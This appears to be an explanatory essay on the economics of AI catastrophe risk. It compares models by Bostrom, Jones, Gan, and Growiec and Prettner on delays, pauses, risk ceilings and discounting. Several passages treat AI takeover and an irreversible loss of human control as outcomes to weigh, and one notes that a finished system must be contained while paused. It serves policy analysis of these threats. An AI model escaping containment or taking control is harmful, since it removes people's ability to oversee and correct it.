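On an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might ever live count. Suppose humanity could last for a million years, and a successful launch would improve every year after it. A delay of 100 years would then lose at most one ten-thousandth of the improved future. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by just over 0.01 percentage points, although hardly anyone alive today would benefit.

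Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. That implies a future of at least 10 million billion lives.

Delay is risky on this view too, because a war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. A rough version replaces the 2.5% yearly death rate in Bostrom's formula with a yearly chance of extinction. If that chance is 0.1%, and the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years instead of 9. The risk at launch would then be 0.9% instead of 19%.

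Defenders of the person-affecting view argue that someone who never exists loses nothing. But if each of 10 million billion possible future people counted for even a millionth as much as a living person, together they would outweigh everyone alive today. The verdict on a long delay therefore depends more on how much possible future people count morally than on the discount rate or the speed of safety research.

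### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for economic growth. In the first of his two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. Another year of use therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more relative to a year's consumption, and they should stop using the AI when that ratio reaches ten.

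How long society should keep using advanced AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which many economists think is more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should never start. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

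In the second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, at the start. If it survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. The number in brackets is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value.

| Diminishing returns to consumption | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
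|---|---|---|
| Mild (about 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Strong (2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Very strong (3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. A year is worth 6 now and would be worth at most 7, however rich people become. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain without the risk, so AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only about 7%.

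This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, since an extra year of life is worth about as much as any other year. Jones assumes that AI could cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With future years also discounted by 1% a year, the weighted length of the future rises from 50 years (1/0.02) to 67 (1/0.015). That increase alone would justify a 25% risk, so most of the 29% in the table comes from longer life.

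Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it if AI also lengthens life. If AI would make everyone infinitely rich and the coefficient is 2, reducing the discount rate to almost zero lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% with wealth alone, and raises it from 30% to 91% with longer lives as well.

The 91% figure, which seems to contradict the impersonal argument for caution, depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the birth rate stays constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. Jones calculates that with a fixed number of births each year instead, and no discounting, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of at most 50%. The second is that people would never achieve the longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine provided them within a century, launching AI would gain only a century of the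 benefit while risking the whole future, and a low discount rate would again favor caution.

Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety improves. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds that option, and its corrected code shows that pausing for some time is best in certain cases.

### Risk from time and risk from each advance

In Jones's first model, the risk recurs every year, while in the second it occurs only once. The difference matters for any proposal to slow AI down. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) distinguishes state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger one. State hazard accumulates over time, while step hazard accumulates with each advance, however fast or slow progress is.

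Suppose developers move through ten levels of capability, one a month. Each advance adds 1 percentage point to the cumulative hazard of catastrophe, and each month adds half a point, for a total of 15 points. At half the speed, the advances still add 10 points, but the months add 10 instead of 5, for a total of 20. Slowing down therefore lowers the risk only if safety researchers use the extra time to reduce the hazards by more than a quarter on average. A complete halt prevents new advances from adding hazard while it lasts, but existing models still add some each month.

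Gan gives a similar result for a rule that limits the computing power for research on more capable models. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because it stretches an 18-month period of development to 30 months. Under the same assumption, an early 12-month pause would lower the risk by 4.7 points. Early models are not very dangerous, and the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous levels of capability more quickly. This assumes that step hazard is only proportional to speed. If haste is dangerous in itself, faster development after a pause could cancel the reduction in risk.

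### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Gan studies two promises a government might make about AI development. One is to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is to limit how late any advance may arrive, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has proposed a cap of about 1% a month for each company and estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped.

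The model follows one company from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model, h is the state hazard per month, and k is the step hazard per unit of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.7 in S halves the hazard.

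Whether the government can keep both promises depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.8 a month, which leaves a 6% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a month. The ceiling in Gan's scenario is 0.049 a month for three companies together, so safety research must reduce that hazard about 57-fold, or by almost six halvings. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

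One policy that can work is to do only safety research for a year and then follow the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Customers get nothing until month 30. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Gan leaves the question open for productivity between 57% and 69% of the assumed level.

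| Policy | Productivity of safety research (1 = assumed level) | Risk of catastrophe | Service value lost over two years | Service value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing to safety | 0.69 | 8% | 100% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then more computing for customers | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

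The cost of the second policy looks prohibitive over two years but modest over five, because AI services grow so fast in the model that the first two years account for only about 7% of the five-year total. A company that needs revenue next year and a government planning for a decade could therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about the policy.

The 8% risk also has a time horizon, because Gan's main model stops counting risk once the final AI system is complete. At that point, the state hazard under the second policy is about 2.5% a month. If the hazard stayed at that level, the following year would add a further risk of about 26%. The 8% figure is therefore convincing only if the finished system is made safe quickly, perhaps by using the system itself to help.

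A monthly ceiling on the hazard also doesn't by itself keep the total risk low. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the hazard reaches the ceiling only near the end.

All these figures rest on judgment. The 75% risk and the estimate that strict risk limits would cut it to 40% both come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that reduction, but nobody has measured how much such research reduces the hazard. Other estimates of the danger, which cover different periods and outcomes, are much lower. One group of forecasters puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, the second policy would cut it to about 0.6%. The loss of services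 would be the same as before, but the policy would avert 9 percentage points of risk instead of 67.

Gan and Bostrom also reach different conclusions about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting about nine months is better only if both safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early findings lose much of their value, and even then the later pause leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%. Bostrom favors a pause near the end, when researchers have the finished system to study. They may disagree mainly because Bostrom's basic models attach no special danger to keeping a finished system undeployed, whereas in Gan's model a powerful system is dangerous even while development is paused. A late pause therefore makes sense only if developers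 can reliably contain the system they are studying.

### When extinction risk is part of the discount rate

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that including the risk of extinction in the discount rate weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who care about their descendants can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but not the extinction of the species. In their model, if the population is constant and people value their descendants' well-being as much as their own, the discount rate equals the yearly risk of extinction.

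A society that comes to believe it is in greater danger should become less patient. At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. At 2% a year it keeps only 36%, so long-term investments look much less attractive, even those that would make extinction less likely. Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe that a measure will lower the risk, they can lower their discount rate at the same time.

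That exception covers much of the AI case, because safety research aims to lower the risk. The paradox still partly holds when a high risk will persist whatever people do. If each future year is worth 1 unit and the yearly hazard is M, the expected value of the future is 1/M. Halving a hazard of 2% a year adds 50 units, while halving a hazard of 0.2% adds 500, because the expected future is longer when the hazard is lower.

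If the danger is concentrated in a single transition, the paradox disappears. Cutting the risk of that transition by 1 percentage point then raises expected value by 1% of the value of the future after it, whether the risk started at 10% or 50%.
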